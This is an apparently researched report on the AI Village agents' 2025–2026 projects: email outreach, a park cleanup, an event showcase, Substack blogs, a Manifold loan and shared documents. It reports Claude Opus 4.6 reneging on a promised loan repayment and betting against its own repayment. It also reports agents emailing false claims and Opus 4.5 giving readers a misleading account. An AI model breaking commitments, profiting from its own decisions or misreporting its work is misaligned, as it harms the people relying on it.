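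Binksmith replied on Twitter the same day. He wrote that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently, so the organisers had not really grappled with the question. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but said that the reaction had been more negative than expected and that the organisers probably should have changed the prompt during the poverty goal. He also defended the experiment. Hawking quotes him in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* as calling it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

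He may be right about the time, since a thank-you note takes seconds to delete. But "until recently" is generous, because the agents had run a large email campaign in September, and the organisers had published their study of some 300 more emails five weeks before Christmas. The study shows that the organisers knew most of those emails contained false claims. They changed the rule only after the emails had upset well-known people. In April 2026 they also began reviewing outreach before it was sent, which is close to what Willison had asked for. Binksmith later explained that the agents often overestimated how much a message would be worth to the recipient, or didn't consider this.

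### What the agents did after the ban

At 10am Pacific time on 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They stopped their campaigns and started preparing contributions to other people's software. At 10:37 he ruled that out too by banning comments and proposed code changes on GitHub.

Once the agents had no way left to approach strangers, several of them worked on "Pull-Based, Consent-Centric Kindness: A Field Guide for AI Village". The guide was for the agents' own use and has a decision tree for judging whether an idea is welcome. GPT-5.1 contributed the line "Kindness without the option to say 'no thanks' is just pressure with a smile."

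Shortly after noon, Atlas Goldberg, who had earlier contacted Opus for an interview, suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help, which might have worked better than emailing strangers. The agents built a web form with consent boxes and a limit on how many requests it would accept. At 12:59pm they asked Binksmith for permission to open it, then spent the afternoon finishing the form and checking Gmail for an answer. Binksmith did not reply before the goal ended that day, and the site apparently remained a prototype.

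### Who wrote back

The numbers of emails here come mainly from the machine summaries and are therefore approximate.

| Goal | Emails | Replies from people |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | More than 25 to professors, plus 3.7 Sonnet's campaign | Almost none |
| Poverty | 60 to 70 or more | 2 refusals, both from Heifer |
| Puzzle game | 120 to 150 | None reported |
| Acts of kindness | 157 or more | 1 warm reply, 1 with detailed feedback, 2 complaints |

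Someone called Isaac Druin sent the feedback to DeepSeek-V3.2. AI Digest doesn't explain what the feedback was about. Binksmith also told DeepSeek about a problem with something it had made available only on its own computer, but he isn't in the table because he is an organiser. Pike and Hickey aren't in the table because they responded in public.

Some replies could be missing, because a few charities had sent automatic messages promising an answer within five working days, and by then the agents had moved on to the puzzle game. But Tekofsky, writing three weeks later, knew of no charity other than Heifer that had answered, so probably few are missing.

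Goldberg is the only outsider in these accounts who clearly wrote to the agents more than once, and Goldberg had contacted them first. None of the strangers the agents emailed is known to have become a regular correspondent.

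## The park cleanup and the San Francisco showcase, 2026

After the organisers banned unsolicited email in December 2025, the agents had to get people to come to them. They organised two events under this restriction in the first half of 2026. In February they had five days to get a park cleaned, and 13 people signed up. By June, when they held a showcase of their work in San Francisco, they also needed the organisers' approval before contacting anyone new. More than 70 people said they would come but only 15 did, although the agents had a proper venue and an experienced event organiser helping them.

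### Two parks and a form nobody could open

The cleanup goal began on Monday, 9 February (Day 314). According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, a machine-generated summary, the agents started by filing complaints with 311, the service for reporting litter, potholes and other non-emergency problems in many American cities. They chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco, where people had gathered in 2025 to hear the agents' story.

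Claude Haiku 4.5 found 260 litter complaints for Devoe Park's zip code, the most of any in New York. The summary attributes all 260 to the park itself, but the zip code also includes streets and other public places, so the case for the park was weaker than it looked. For Mission Dolores, the agents found 23 cases involving trash in 30 days.

The agents put up a public website for volunteers and kept their plans in a shared GitHub repository, using accounts they already had. They also wrote safety rules, templates for recording evidence of a cleanup, and procedures for handling sign-ups. The sign-up form took hours. One agent had made a Google Form, but they couldn't work out which of them owned it or how to see the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept posting links that didn't work and apologised for its "repeated, catastrophic failures". The agents had made similar mistakes with the RSVP forms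 for the story event eight months earlier.

Volunteers made many of their arrangements on GitHub instead, in a public discussion thread on the agents' repository. This worked for people with a GitHub account, but most people who might volunteer for a park cleanup probably don't have one.

The agents also meant to advertise on Twitter, through accounts they believed were called @sonnet4_5_ and @claude_37_. GPT-5.2 found that the Sonnet 4.5 account did not exist, and the agents couldn't find the other one either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did have a Twitter account, which had the agents' largest audience. They may have been unable to use it because they misremembered its name.

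They asked for human helpers in both cities too, and nobody responded all week.

### The volunteer who didn't wait for Saturday

The most useful person was Alice, a volunteer nobody had asked to help, who went by bearsharktopus-dev. By the second day, she was sharing the project on Tumblr, where she wrote in her tags that this was what she had always wanted AI to be and described it as a way to inspire people "to do even more nice things sometimes". She later organised her own group of volunteers for the cleanup.

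Alice wrote to the agents repeatedly, unlike the strangers they had emailed in the autumn, and they had not emailed her first. The agents helped attract volunteers by publishing research articles on subjects such as why parks get dirty. On Wednesday, Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the second person to sign up for Mission Dolores had cited that article as the reason. This is slim evidence that the articles had an effect, but the agents had less for most of the emails they sent in 2025.

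On Thursday, two days before the planned event, Alice reported that she had cleaned a park in Philadelphia. She sent before-and-after photographs and a detailed account. AI Digest describes this as the project's first documented cleanup. The agents' articles had apparently given her the idea, but the agents had not chosen the park, set the date or recruited anyone for it.

### The wrong park and the wrong date

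Ten minutes before Alice's report appeared in the chat, Gemini 3 Pro found that all the agents' documents about Devoe Park gave the wrong address. Volunteers who followed it would have gone to Fort Independence Park, an estimated three miles away, according to the summary. The agents had copied the address into dozens of files in several repositories and had to correct each one. Six people had already signed up for Devoe Park, and it's unclear whether any of them had noted the wrong address.

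On Friday, the agents discovered that the event's downloadable calendar file showed the wrong day, an error they had already fixed once. They also sent confirmation emails, but spam filters quarantined many of them, so the GitHub thread was the more reliable source of information. The volunteers had largely organised themselves there, and Alice joked that "now we just need the robots to figure out" that everyone was coming at noon on Saturday.

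San Francisco's parks department told the agents it needed three to four weeks to coordinate a cleanup, and only three people had signed up. The agents postponed the event and concentrated on Devoe Park. Someone must have contacted the department to get this answer. If an agent emailed it unprompted, that would have broken the December rule, though asking a parks department about a park is very different from sending a programmer an unwanted thank-you note.

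By the end of Friday, Devoe Park had ten sign-ups, four more than the day before. Alice was bringing a group of four, which could account for the entire increase. Jake and Caleb had also confirmed they were coming.

### What is known about the Saturday

The summary ends on Friday, 13 February, but concludes that the agents succeeded in recruiting people to clean a park. For Devoe Park, that was a prediction, since the cleanup was scheduled for the next day. The Village normally ran only on weekdays, so the agents were probably offline when the volunteers were supposed to meet.

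The best evidence that the cleanup took place comes from the following week. AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, another machine summary, lists a toolkit for organising cleanups that the agents based on "real experience from AI Village's Devoe Park cleanup". It also reports that the agents added a set of "Devoe metrics" to their files on 19 February. In June, Binksmith gave organising a park cleanup as an example of what the agents do.

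People probably cleaned Devoe Park, but these sources don't give the number who came or how much litter they collected. The agents presumably wrote the toolkit's description themselves, so it probably isn't independent evidence, and the "metrics" could be sign-ups instead of results from the day. Binksmith is in a better position to know, but his remark could refer to the whole project, including Philadelphia.

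### A toolkit in search of another cleanup

The agents turned their materials from the cleanup into several new projects. One is a toolkit with templates, checklists and a basic website that other people can copy for their own parks. The agents also made a general guide to community projects and an interactive archive of stories about the cleanup. After publishing the wrong date twice, they made a set of tools for creating and checking calendar files.

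On 19 February, Haiku 4.5 repaired an automatic check for calendar files, and the agents confirmed that the file for Mission Dolores was marked cancelled. The file almost certainly belonged to the postponed cleanup. AI Digest says it was for the Resonance event, but that had taken place in the same park the previous June. The agents had moved on to other work, and there is no sign that they ever set a new date for the cleanup.

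It is also unclear whether anyone outside the Village has used the toolkit. Agents inside it had an obvious opportunity to do so in June, when four of them had to organise a public event, but the toolkit doesn't appear in AI Digest's account of that week. This fits Kozobarich's observation that the agents record their lessons in great detail but rarely go back to them. Only part of the toolkit would have been relevant, since an indoor showcase doesn't need litter pickers, but a checklist for confirming addresses and dates is useful for any event.

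### Schiavo and the showcase

On Monday, 8 June (Day 433), Tekofsky told the agents in the room for the strongest models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6) to organise an event in San Francisco. The eleven agents in the other room had the goal of surprising each other. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a machine summary of both goals, reports that GPT-5.5 suggested a field day for humans and AIs, while Opus 4.8 suggested a showcase and meetup. The agents had combined the two ideas before Larissa Schiavo joined the chat.

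The day before the Dolores Park event, Schiavo had offered to host it, partly out of curiosity and partly to learn about the psychology of AI models. This time her job was to assist the agents from the start. She offered them The Fold, which holds about 150 people, or Vivarium, which holds about 300. They chose The Fold and she signed the rental agreement. The venue had been paid for by mid-afternoon, most likely by the organisers, though AI Digest doesn't say who paid.

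A page on the invitation site Partiful also went online that afternoon, but it's unclear who published it. If Partiful still required the text-message code that had stopped o3 a year earlier, the agents would have needed help from someone with a phone.

This time, Opus 4.8 noticed that the address was wrong before it reached the flyers. The Fold is on 26th Street, not 29th. GPT-5.5 added about 20 batches of changes to a planning repository, covering the schedule, food, printing, volunteers and a ranking of journalists. By Tuesday there was so much duplication that Schiavo asked the agents to tidy it up, and they reduced the instructions to one main document.

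There is no record that the agents contacted the journalists on their list, which would have required approval. The organisers' newsletter announced the event on Monday night, and by Tuesday 37 people had said they were going. The number passed 50 later that day and eventually exceeded 70. GPT-5.5 had drafted a short text for the newsletter, but the organisers had built up its readership.

The division of work was roughly this:

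| Part of the event | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | Chose between two | Schiavo offered both and signed the rental |
| Publicity | Drafted a newsletter item | The organisers sent the newsletter |
| Print | Prepared the files and found two serious errors | Schiavo made header images and went to FedEx when her printer broke |
| Supplies | Wrote food plans | Schiavo did the shopping |
| Guests' websites | Built and tested them | The organisers supplied hosting; Schiavo suggested one and tested them at the venue |
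| Speaking | Wrote their lines | Binksmith added a tool to read them aloud |
| Running the evening | Gave instructions and talked to guests | Schiavo hosted, with several helpers |

AI Digest says on its page that after receiving their goal the agents worked "almost entirely autonomously". That is reasonable for the eleven agents trying to surprise each other, but misleading for the showcase. Schiavo was available all week and did everything that required a body, a signature or a car. She also sometimes overruled the agents, for example by getting them to drop their policy against printing QR codes. The agents influenced her work too. They kept a to-do list for her, and on the night of the showcase she asked them to put instructions for running it at the top.

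### The guestbook and the wall

The agents received their Cloudflare hosting and the aivillage.dev domain on Wednesday. Within 90 minutes, the agents in the other room had put 13 services online. Claude Opus 4.6 built a guestbook and a "time capsule" of messages that would open at 7pm on Saturday, when the showcase was due to begin.

Claude Fable 5, which had joined the Village on Tuesday, did much of the work on the event's websites. At Schiavo's suggestion, it built the Artifact Wall, which let guests send haikus, headlines and other short texts from their phones to a projected page. It also built Prompt Relay, a game in which guests used one phone to develop a prompt in three stages.

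A few hours after joining, Fable 5 tested the plans for the event by imagining a guest called Sam, who was shy, not technical, and would not ask for help. It found that Sam would get stuck at an activity station, see outdated times on the schedule and open a broken web page. The agents fixed these problems the same day. Fable 5 could not attend the event because Anthropic had suspended access to it under a US government export control directive.

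The guests used the wall more than the guestbook. Their 13 submissions to it included a plan for a "Blue Brine Banquet" for Dead Sea oceanographers at a dim sum restaurant. The name Nox appears on at least two of them, so some guests contributed more than once. Before the doors opened, Opus 4.8 had noticed two spam messages among the test entries. The agent responsible for clearing the wall was paused, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, following from the other room, found the moderation key in a configuration file and hid the messages.

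The guestbook had 16 entries by the end of the evening. According to AI Digest, agents wrote the first 15, and then someone called J. sent greetings from Europe. But in the same summary, AI Digest attributes an earlier anonymous entry, "wow, a bird", to a visitor, so the guestbook had one or two human entries, including the one from J., who wasn't at the event.

### Waiting for Kimi

The agents had rehearsed a group demonstration on Thursday. Four of them delivered their parts in the right order in under two and a half minutes, and Opus 4.8 called it "a textbook take". That still averages up to 37 seconds per agent, which is slow for people waiting in a room.

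On Saturday evening, Schiavo cued Opus 4.8 for the welcome speech while it was consolidating its memory. Opus could not see the chat until it had finished, and took 69 seconds to respond. GPT-5.5 told Opus that its turn had come. The agents then forgot to use the command that reads their words aloud and had to repeat their lines. Schiavo called Kimi K2.6 twice before it delivered the last line.

Kimi went silent again during the group demonstration. Schiavo asked in the chat whether it was awake, then suggested improvising. Opus 4.8 told the audience that Kimi's answer would remain "a happy mystery". Kimi later explained that it had started consolidating during the demonstration. It resolved never to consolidate during a live slot and to check the chat every 15 seconds.

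The agents also had very little idea of what was happening in the room. When a guest called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera, Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. Toshi also complained that the event looked like a "generic AI creativity lab". Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had planned cautiously, partly because they couldn't see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people. Whether or not they felt fear, the explanation fits the planning documents, which were full of paper versions and fallbacks.

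The attendance figure of 15 presumably came from someone who was there, and may or may not include Schiavo's helpers. It was about a fifth of the number who had said they were going and a tenth of The Fold's capacity. The Dolores Park event drew 23 people, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*. Replying on Partiful is quick and free, and some newsletter readers may have wanted to show support without seriously planning to come. Meanwhile, the online gallery that Gemini 3.1 Pro and others were filling in the other room reached 253 pages.

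### What five days were enough for

The agents had five working days before each event. In February this ended their plans for Mission Dolores, because the city department they had to deal with needed up to four weeks. The deadline was less of a problem in June, when Schiavo gave them a choice of private venues and signed the contract within hours. The agents didn't have to make phone calls, negotiate a price or find money, all of which they had failed to do in 2025. Because of the newsletter, they also didn't have to look for an audience on sites where they were unwelcome.

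The agents hardly had to find a venue or publicise the event, so this doesn't show that the models had become good at either. The details are better evidence of improvement. The agents noticed on the first day that the address for The Fold was wrong, whereas those organising the cleanup took until the fourth day to notice their own wrong address. Fable 5 also looked at the materials from a guest's point of view before any guests saw them. But these were different models with a different task, and Schiavo was also checking the work, so two events can't show how much of the improvement came from the agents.

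The agents still duplicated each other's work, as they had in February, when they built several systems that did the same job. On the day of the showcase, Opus 4.8 wrote a one-page guide for Schiavo's helpers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced that it had written the same file. This happened several times that day. Slow responses were a new problem, mainly because the organisers had kept the agents running on a Saturday evening, whereas volunteers at Devoe Park with a question at noon would probably have waited until the following week for an answer.

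After the showcase, the organisers asked each agent for one thing that had gone well and one to improve. The agents proposed a better way to perceive the room and a rule that another agent should take over if one went quiet for about 30 seconds. AI Digest reports that on Monday they moved on to reducing global suffering and within eleven minutes put a website of safety advice online.

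## Substack blogs and a Manifold loan

Hardly any of the strangers the agents emailed in 2025 replied, but people who found the agents' blogs wrote to them, and some became regular correspondents. A blog keeps its subscribers after the agent has moved on to another goal and forgotten what it told them. An account on a betting site likewise keeps its balance, and its owner can still owe money. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to repay a stranger's loan of play money. During the argument that followed, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped recognising messages it had sent the day before.

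### Ten blogs

On 17 November 2025 (Day 230) the organisers asked each agent to start a blog on Substack, respond to other bloggers and build an audience. According to AI Digest's machine summary, *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere*, most of the agents immediately ran into CAPTCHAs, verification loops or missing sign-in buttons, but seven had published a first post within 40 minutes. Binksmith writes that some agents joined Substack through their supplied Google accounts. Viewers could no longer solve CAPTCHAs for them in the chat, so the agents probably got through on their own, though the summary doesn't cover how.

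*The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), by Zack M. Davis, who followed the blogs closely, lists ten of them. On 27 November, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four Claude models each published a post. The OpenAI models had mostly stopped. GPT-5 and o3 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 nothing since the third. o3 wrote one more post, a farewell before it left the Village. Claude Opus 4.1 was leaving too, so two of the ten blogs lost their authors within a fortnight.

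The agents spent much of their time on other work. o3 tried to repair an automated process in a code repository left over from the poverty goal, and got several other agents to help. Claude Haiku 4.5 led a campaign to post comments on blogs about data analysis. The agents counted 50 placements and a 100% success rate, which is hard to believe because, according to the same summary, every major platform required a login and many had paywalls or closed comment sections.

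One human reader of the posts, Ophira, made a memorial poem out of typed characters for o3 and Opus 4.1, and others discussed consciousness and identity with the agents in the comments.

### The reply Opus 4.5 thought it had imagined

Claude Opus 4.5 joined on 25 November. It spent more time on its blog than the others did and answered nearly everyone. A reader called Anomie told it, without explaining why, that a couplet by Yeats would be "important soon", and Opus 4.5 copied the couplet into its memory under a heading marked "CRITICAL". Davis then asked in a comment whether Opus 4.5's training to follow instructions made it too gullible for long tasks where people and other agents could tell it things.

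Opus 4.5 replied on 27 November and mentioned the reply in the chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the message, thought Davis had written to it, and searched its own four posts for the comment. When it found nothing, it warned the others about a "false completion", the agents' term for work an agent wrongly believes it has done.

Opus 4.5 looked for its answer to Davis by clicking on a comment icon, got an empty reply box and concluded that it had hallucinated the answer. It posted a second answer and then found the first, but still published an article saying that it had hallucinated. A reader called Ashika explained that it hadn't. Opus 4.1 also wrote a response to Davis's question, apparently believing that the question was meant for it.

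The agents also noticed that they saw different numbers of comments on o3's farewell post. Haiku 4.5 saw seven, o3 saw nine, and GPT-5.1 saw a heading that gave a count of ten, but no comments below it. They decided that they were living in "divergent realities". Opus 4.5's trouble with the reply box suggests instead that Substack displays comments differently on different pages and that the agents misread some of them. New comments could also have arrived between visits.

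### Two thousand subscribers

On 6 July 2026, according to AI Digest, the organisers gave 22 agents a different goal each, and Opus 4.5's was to get as many subscribers as it could for its Substack blog. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, also a machine summary, says the count stayed at around 1,900 for months. It passed 2,000 after the agent had given thousands of likes, presumably to other people's posts and comments, and finished at roughly 2,089 to 2,148, which is 10% to 13% above the plateau. The summary doesn't give a count for the start of the goal, so many of the 1,900 may already have been subscribers in July.

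Opus 4.5 interviewed a banana and held long, serious exchanges with readers such as Scott H., Erin Grace and Caelum. It also published guest posts by GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which couldn't post on Substack itself. When a reader called Kira found seven errors in a post titled "Better Ruins", Opus 4.5 published a dated correction. It later admitted that it had printed a reader's name without asking.

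After the goal ended, Opus 4.5 worked on a census of AI agents. In December the organisers told the agents to maximise their own joy, and Opus 4.5 went back to writing. In a few days it wrote more than 200 short essays and posted them on a new website called Quiet Words. AI Digest doesn't mention any of them being sent to the blog's 2,000 subscribers.

### Borrowing mana

In the same round of goals, Claude Opus 4.6 had to win as much mana as possible on Manifold, a prediction market website where users bet play money, called mana (Ṁ), on questions about the future. If the market puts the chance of an event at 40%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.40 and pays Ṁ1 if the event happens or nothing if it doesn't. Users can sell their shares before the question is settled, but a large sale lowers the price they get. They can also send each other managrams, which are messages with at least Ṁ10 attached.

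AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the agent's starting balance as Ṁ500 but doesn't explain how it registered. Opus 4.6 then accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000 from a Manifold user called Bayesian, which Opus 4.5 relayed to it. AI Digest has since published a first-person post about the loan, *The Ṁ5,000 Loan*. According to its subtitle, the agent bet all of the money on tennis.

At least a large part of the money went on Jannik Sinner, one of the world's top tennis players. The viewer floomf2653 found in the replays of Opus 4.6's reasoning that it had hallucinated Sinner winning two Grand Slam titles, the biggest in the sport. By the time Opus 4.6 realised its mistake, the loan was due the next day. Most of the following timeline comes from floomf2653, whose times are approximate.

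| Pacific time | Events |
|---|---|
| 5 August | Opus 4.6 writes that it "absolutely" intends to repay |
| 6 August, around noon | It notices that the loan is due the next day and that it has no free mana, and considers selling its Sinner shares at a loss |
| 1:55pm | Opus 4.5 asks the Manifold users aydi, eternal and crthpl to send money; immediately afterwards, someone breaks into Opus 4.6's account and takes most of its mana |
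| 2:24pm | Through Opus 4.5, crthpl asks Opus 4.6 to send all its mana to Bayesian; Opus 4.6 refuses to act on a relayed message |
| 3:24pm | GLM-5.2 warns the chat of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" |
| 3:57pm | Opus 4.6 rewrites a line in its memory about ignoring spam, which now tells it to ignore "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign" |
| 7 August, 9:42am | Opus 4.5 finds messages to aydi that it doesn't remember sending |
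| 12:07pm | Opus 4.6 announces that it won't repay, even if aydi gives it the full amount |

The thief got in with Opus 4.6's token, a key that lets software use an account. The agent had left the token in a file that others could read. According to AI Digest, the thief took Ṁ1,765 and the agent got it back. floomf2653 reports that people later considered the break-in "white hat", meaning the hacker wanted to expose a weakness, not profit from it.

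Opus 4.6 had no free mana when it promised to repay the loan, but by the next morning it apparently had enough. A user called JimAusman had sent it Ṁ5,000 and asked it to spend the money on the debt, and dozens of others had sent Ṁ10 each, mostly because telling it to pay cost that much. The agents put its balance at over Ṁ5,800. Opus 4.6 now refused to repay, objecting that sending Ṁ5,150, presumably the loan plus interest, would "gut" its balance and contradict its goal.

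Opus 4.6 also bought NO in a market that Manifold users had opened on whether it would repay. Its own decision would settle the market, so it stood to profit from defaulting at the expense of users who had bet that it would repay. Before the refusal, it had sent Bayesian Ṁ100 as a sign of good faith. Neither AI Digest nor floomf2653 mentions any later payment.

### Offers that looked like an attack

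Several Manifold users wrote to Opus 4.5's Substack suggesting ways to settle the debt. One of them, aydi, offered to replace the mana that Opus 4.6 would have to give up and to cover the interest, so that the agent could pay Bayesian without losing anything. Opus 4.5 considered this very suspicious. It scrolled up and found messages in its own name asking for all the mana to go to Bayesian, the opposite of what the agents had since agreed on. It told the others that someone had impersonated it.

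floomf2653 traces the mistake to one missing message. On the afternoon of 6 August, Opus 4.5 had passed crthpl's demand on to aydi. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told crthpl and eternal but forgot aydi, so the conversation with aydi ended on the demand. By the next morning Opus 4.5 no longer remembered sending it.

This explanation is convincing because it accounts for the exact wording that puzzled Opus 4.5, and because Opus 4.5 had disowned its own writing before. In November it trusted another agent's report over what it had written itself, and decided that it had never replied to Davis. In August it trusted the story that all the agents were telling. The suspicion wasn't absurd, though, because someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account less than a day earlier.

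GLM-5.2 had been keeping a numbered list of manipulation attempts, which the agents called "Pattern 14". The supposed impersonation fitted the list well, and GLM-5.2 added it as instance 66. It had logged instance 58 on the afternoon of 6 August. GLM-5.2 could have questioned the claim of impersonation instead, since its goal in this round was to look after the agents' wellbeing. A month before, the agents had talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of a similar belief that an enemy was interfering with it.

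### Did GLM-5.2 cause the refusal?

floomf2653 goes further and argues that GLM-5.2's warnings led Opus 4.6 to break its promise. On this reading, the theft made the agents expect an attack, GLM-5.2 described every later request for repayment as part of one, and Opus 4.6 wrote that description into its memory. After that, it stopped thinking of repayment as the honest thing to do and began to think of it as giving in.

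The timing and wording support this, since Opus 4.6 changed its memory 33 minutes after GLM-5.2's warning and used almost the same words. floomf2653 dates GLM-5.2's monitoring to 5 August, before the theft, but this must be a slip, since the replay links have timestamps from 6 August. The agents also reinterpreted the managrams in a way that suited them. At first they counted the messages as pressure, but in a later draft post, which floomf2653 was answering, three of them described the mana sent with those messages as a community spontaneously repairing the damage from the theft.

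Still, Opus 4.6 had its own reason not to repay the loan, because the organisers had told it to maximise its mana and repaying would reduce its balance. It gave this reason on 7 August, and this can also explain the bet on NO, which GLM-5.2's concern for its peace of mind can't. Opus 4.6 had also turned down crthpl's first request an hour before GLM-5.2 warned of a campaign, although it objected then only to acting on a relayed message, not to repaying. GLM-5.2 probably made it easier for Opus 4.6 to do what its goal already rewarded, but a single case can't show whether Opus 4.6 would have repaid the loan without the warnings.

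GLM-5.2 was partly right, since people were putting pressure on Opus 4.6, and floomf2653 writes that most of them stood to gain mana if it repaid the loan. But asking a borrower to repay a loan isn't an attack, and people who have made the same bet will ask for the same thing without coordinating.

Opus 4.5 then gave its blog subscribers the agents' version of the default, in a post that presented the refusal as an AI holding firm under pressure. Opus 4.5 had relayed the loan and was still arguing with the people trying to settle it. It wrongly believed that one of them had impersonated it.

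### What was left of the debt

No one lost real money. If the Ṁ100 was the only repayment, Bayesian lost Ṁ4,900 of play money, and JimAusman's Ṁ5,000 did not go where it was meant to. Opus 4.6 gained little from defaulting. It spent its effort on a program that placed a small bet every day to collect Manifold's bonus for regular users, and it finished the goal with Ṁ44.25 in cash and about 45 unsettled bets. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with the same goal, turned down a loan from a Manifold user and kept a public record of every trade. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives its realised trading profit as Ṁ1,515.47. That profit is not directly comparable with Opus 4.6's cash balance, but it shows that GPT-5.6 Sol did well enough without borrowing.

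Opus 4.6 still knew about the loan and the amount on 7 August, two days after its promise, so forgetfulness doesn't explain its refusal to pay. Later, when the organisers asked the agents to look back at the end of the goal, it had to recover the episode from the Village's history, according to AI Digest. It then described its promise, its refusal and its bet on NO without making excuses. Just before that search, a message from Bayesian would have reached an agent that no longer remembered borrowing anything. If the line from 6 August was still in its memory, the agent would also have had an instruction to ignore the message.

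## Shared documents, websites and code repositories

Since the project's first weeks, the agents have written things down to guard against forgetting them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, no longer remembered its unpaid loan and had to search the Village's history when it looked back on the episode. The agents also write plans, trackers, guides and websites, mostly for each other. In 2025 the most common problem was that other agents couldn't open them, while by 2026 they usually could but rarely did.

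### Files that the other agents couldn't open

During the 2025 fundraiser, the agents kept their plans and donation figures in Google Drive, which comes with their supplied accounts. When an agent set a file to "Anyone with the link" and shared it, the others would get a "Page Not Found" error. According to AI Digest's machine summary, they checked the permissions, tested links in private browser windows and emailed the help desk. They also made replacement documents, which failed in the same way. On the last day, o3 was the only agent that could see its own spreadsheets, so it copied updates into the chat by hand.

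The same summary, written by a Claude model, gives an estimate of about 47 unnecessary Google Docs but does not explain which documents were counted. Tekofsky does confirm that the agents spent so much time on documents, progress trackers and "insight reports" that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. GPT-4.1 wrote many documents that nobody used, as well as incorrect reports on what other agents were doing.

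Gemini 2.5 Pro worked around the problem by sharing a banner image for social media through Limewire, a public file-sharing service, instead of Google Drive. This got the finished file to the other agents, but Limewire would not have let them edit a plan together.

Tekofsky reports that the agents learned only on Day 35 that each had its own computer. They had thought they all shared one, so they had little reason to expect that a file saved on one agent's computer would be missing from another's.

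The errors continued after the fundraiser. AI Digest reports that o3 sent the help desk five emails in 48 hours without getting an answer. Miller, one of the organisers, then changed the Google Workspace settings. The agents could then find some files by searching, but they still couldn't browse the folder. Since his change had some effect, settings outside the agents' control were probably part of the cause. The agents also often posted incomplete links. Both problems can lead to the same error page, so the page doesn't help an agent work out which one it has.

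On 14 May 2025 Binksmith told the agents to stop using Google Docs and rely on the chat and their memories. He had noticed that at least three of the four were usually writing documents when he looked in. The agents saved his instruction with "do-not-prune" flags to keep it when they shortened their memories. Five days later, they were using Google Drive again to search for the draft of their Dolores Park story.

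### The unshareable form

In August 2025 the agents used a three-day break between goals to plan the "Global Data Mosaic". They wanted people around the world to send in photographs of their surroundings with readings of temperature, noise and air quality. o3 made a Google Form for this and reported that it opened in a private browser window, but nobody else could open it. According to AI Digest's machine-generated summary, the agents tried four addresses over a day and suspected that Google's servers were broken.

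A Google Form has one address for editing it and another for filling it in. The summary suggests that o3 kept copying the editing address. That would explain why o3, as the form's owner, could open it when the others couldn't. It wouldn't explain the successful test in a private window, where o3 would not have been signed in, unless o3 tested a different link from the ones it shared.

Miller found the right link the next day and pasted it into the chat. The form now opened for everyone, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could type in it. The agents blamed a fault in the others' version of Firefox. They may have been right, though they often blamed software for their own misclicks.

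By then they had written documentation, code to process the answers and a monitoring dashboard, but nobody had been able to submit any data. They had also announced a launch for 20 August. On 18 August the organisers gave them a new goal, to complete as many computer games as possible, and there is no sign that the launch took place.

### Writing instead of acting

The agents often wrote about a task when they were supposed to be doing it. AI Digest's timeline has several examples from the summer and autumn of 2025:

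- Asked to design a benchmark and test themselves on it, they spent two weeks on the documentation before the organisers told them to take the tests.
- During the week of computer games, o3 scrolled through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet.
- During a debating tournament, the agents gave up debating to document "bugs", and they couldn't reproduce 48% of those they had reported.
- Asked to help each other overcome recurring problems, they wrote a "Mutual-Aid Playbook" while struggling with duplicate folders and corrupted documents.

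Tekofsky names o3 and GPT-5 as the worst offenders for neglecting goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets. On 6 October Binksmith let the agents choose their own goals, provided they did not create documents or spreadsheets or track supposed bugs. According to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was writing an "AI Ethics and Governance Framework 2025" by the third day, followed by a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days.

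One likely reason for this habit is that an agent can always finish a document, whereas posting on Reddit or finding a venue depends on websites and people that may turn it away. Newer models seem less prone to it. As of February 2026, Tekofsky had not seen GPT-5.2 abandon a goal to work on spreadsheets.

### Seven personal websites

On 13 October 2025 the organisers asked the seven agents then in the Village to build personal websites. Most used Netlify, a hosting company whose Netlify Drop service publishes an uploaded folder of files at a public web address. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had sites online on the first day, according to the machine-generated summary in AI Digest's *Each agent*. Five agents eventually got sites online on their own.

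Netlify gave the sites random names, such as "resilient-pudding", and protected them with a password, which confused the agents until they discovered what it was. They could get a permanent address by opening an account, and signing in with Google worked reliably. Once the password was gone, anyone could open the site, so the agents avoided most of the trouble they had with sharing in Google Drive.

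xAI's Grok 4 got nowhere. It couldn't open its terminal, ran into a CAPTCHA on the code-hosting site GitLab, and repeatedly failed to write an email to the help desk. Claude 3.7 Sonnet built Grok 4's entire website and put it online. o3 also took most of the week, partly because it was repairing another project and couldn't get GitHub to accept its access token.

All seven sites were up by 17 October. Opus 4.1 visited them and described their colour schemes. AI Digest's account mentions no other visitors. GPT-5 had published charts of its personality test results with a SHA-256 hash for each file, so that anyone could check whether the files had been altered.

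### Why code repositories worked better

In early October, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried four online tools for collaborative writing and decided that all of them had critical bugs. It then proposed that the agents use Git, which programmers use to work on shared files. The other agents all agreed the following week. Gemini next spent two days trying to format a Google Doc, apparently the proposal, and needed three human helpers before one succeeded.

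Git keeps a project in a repository, a folder that preserves earlier versions of its files. Each agent edits its own copy and then uploads ("pushes") the changes to a shared copy on GitHub. If two agents have edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict, and one of them has to decide what to keep.

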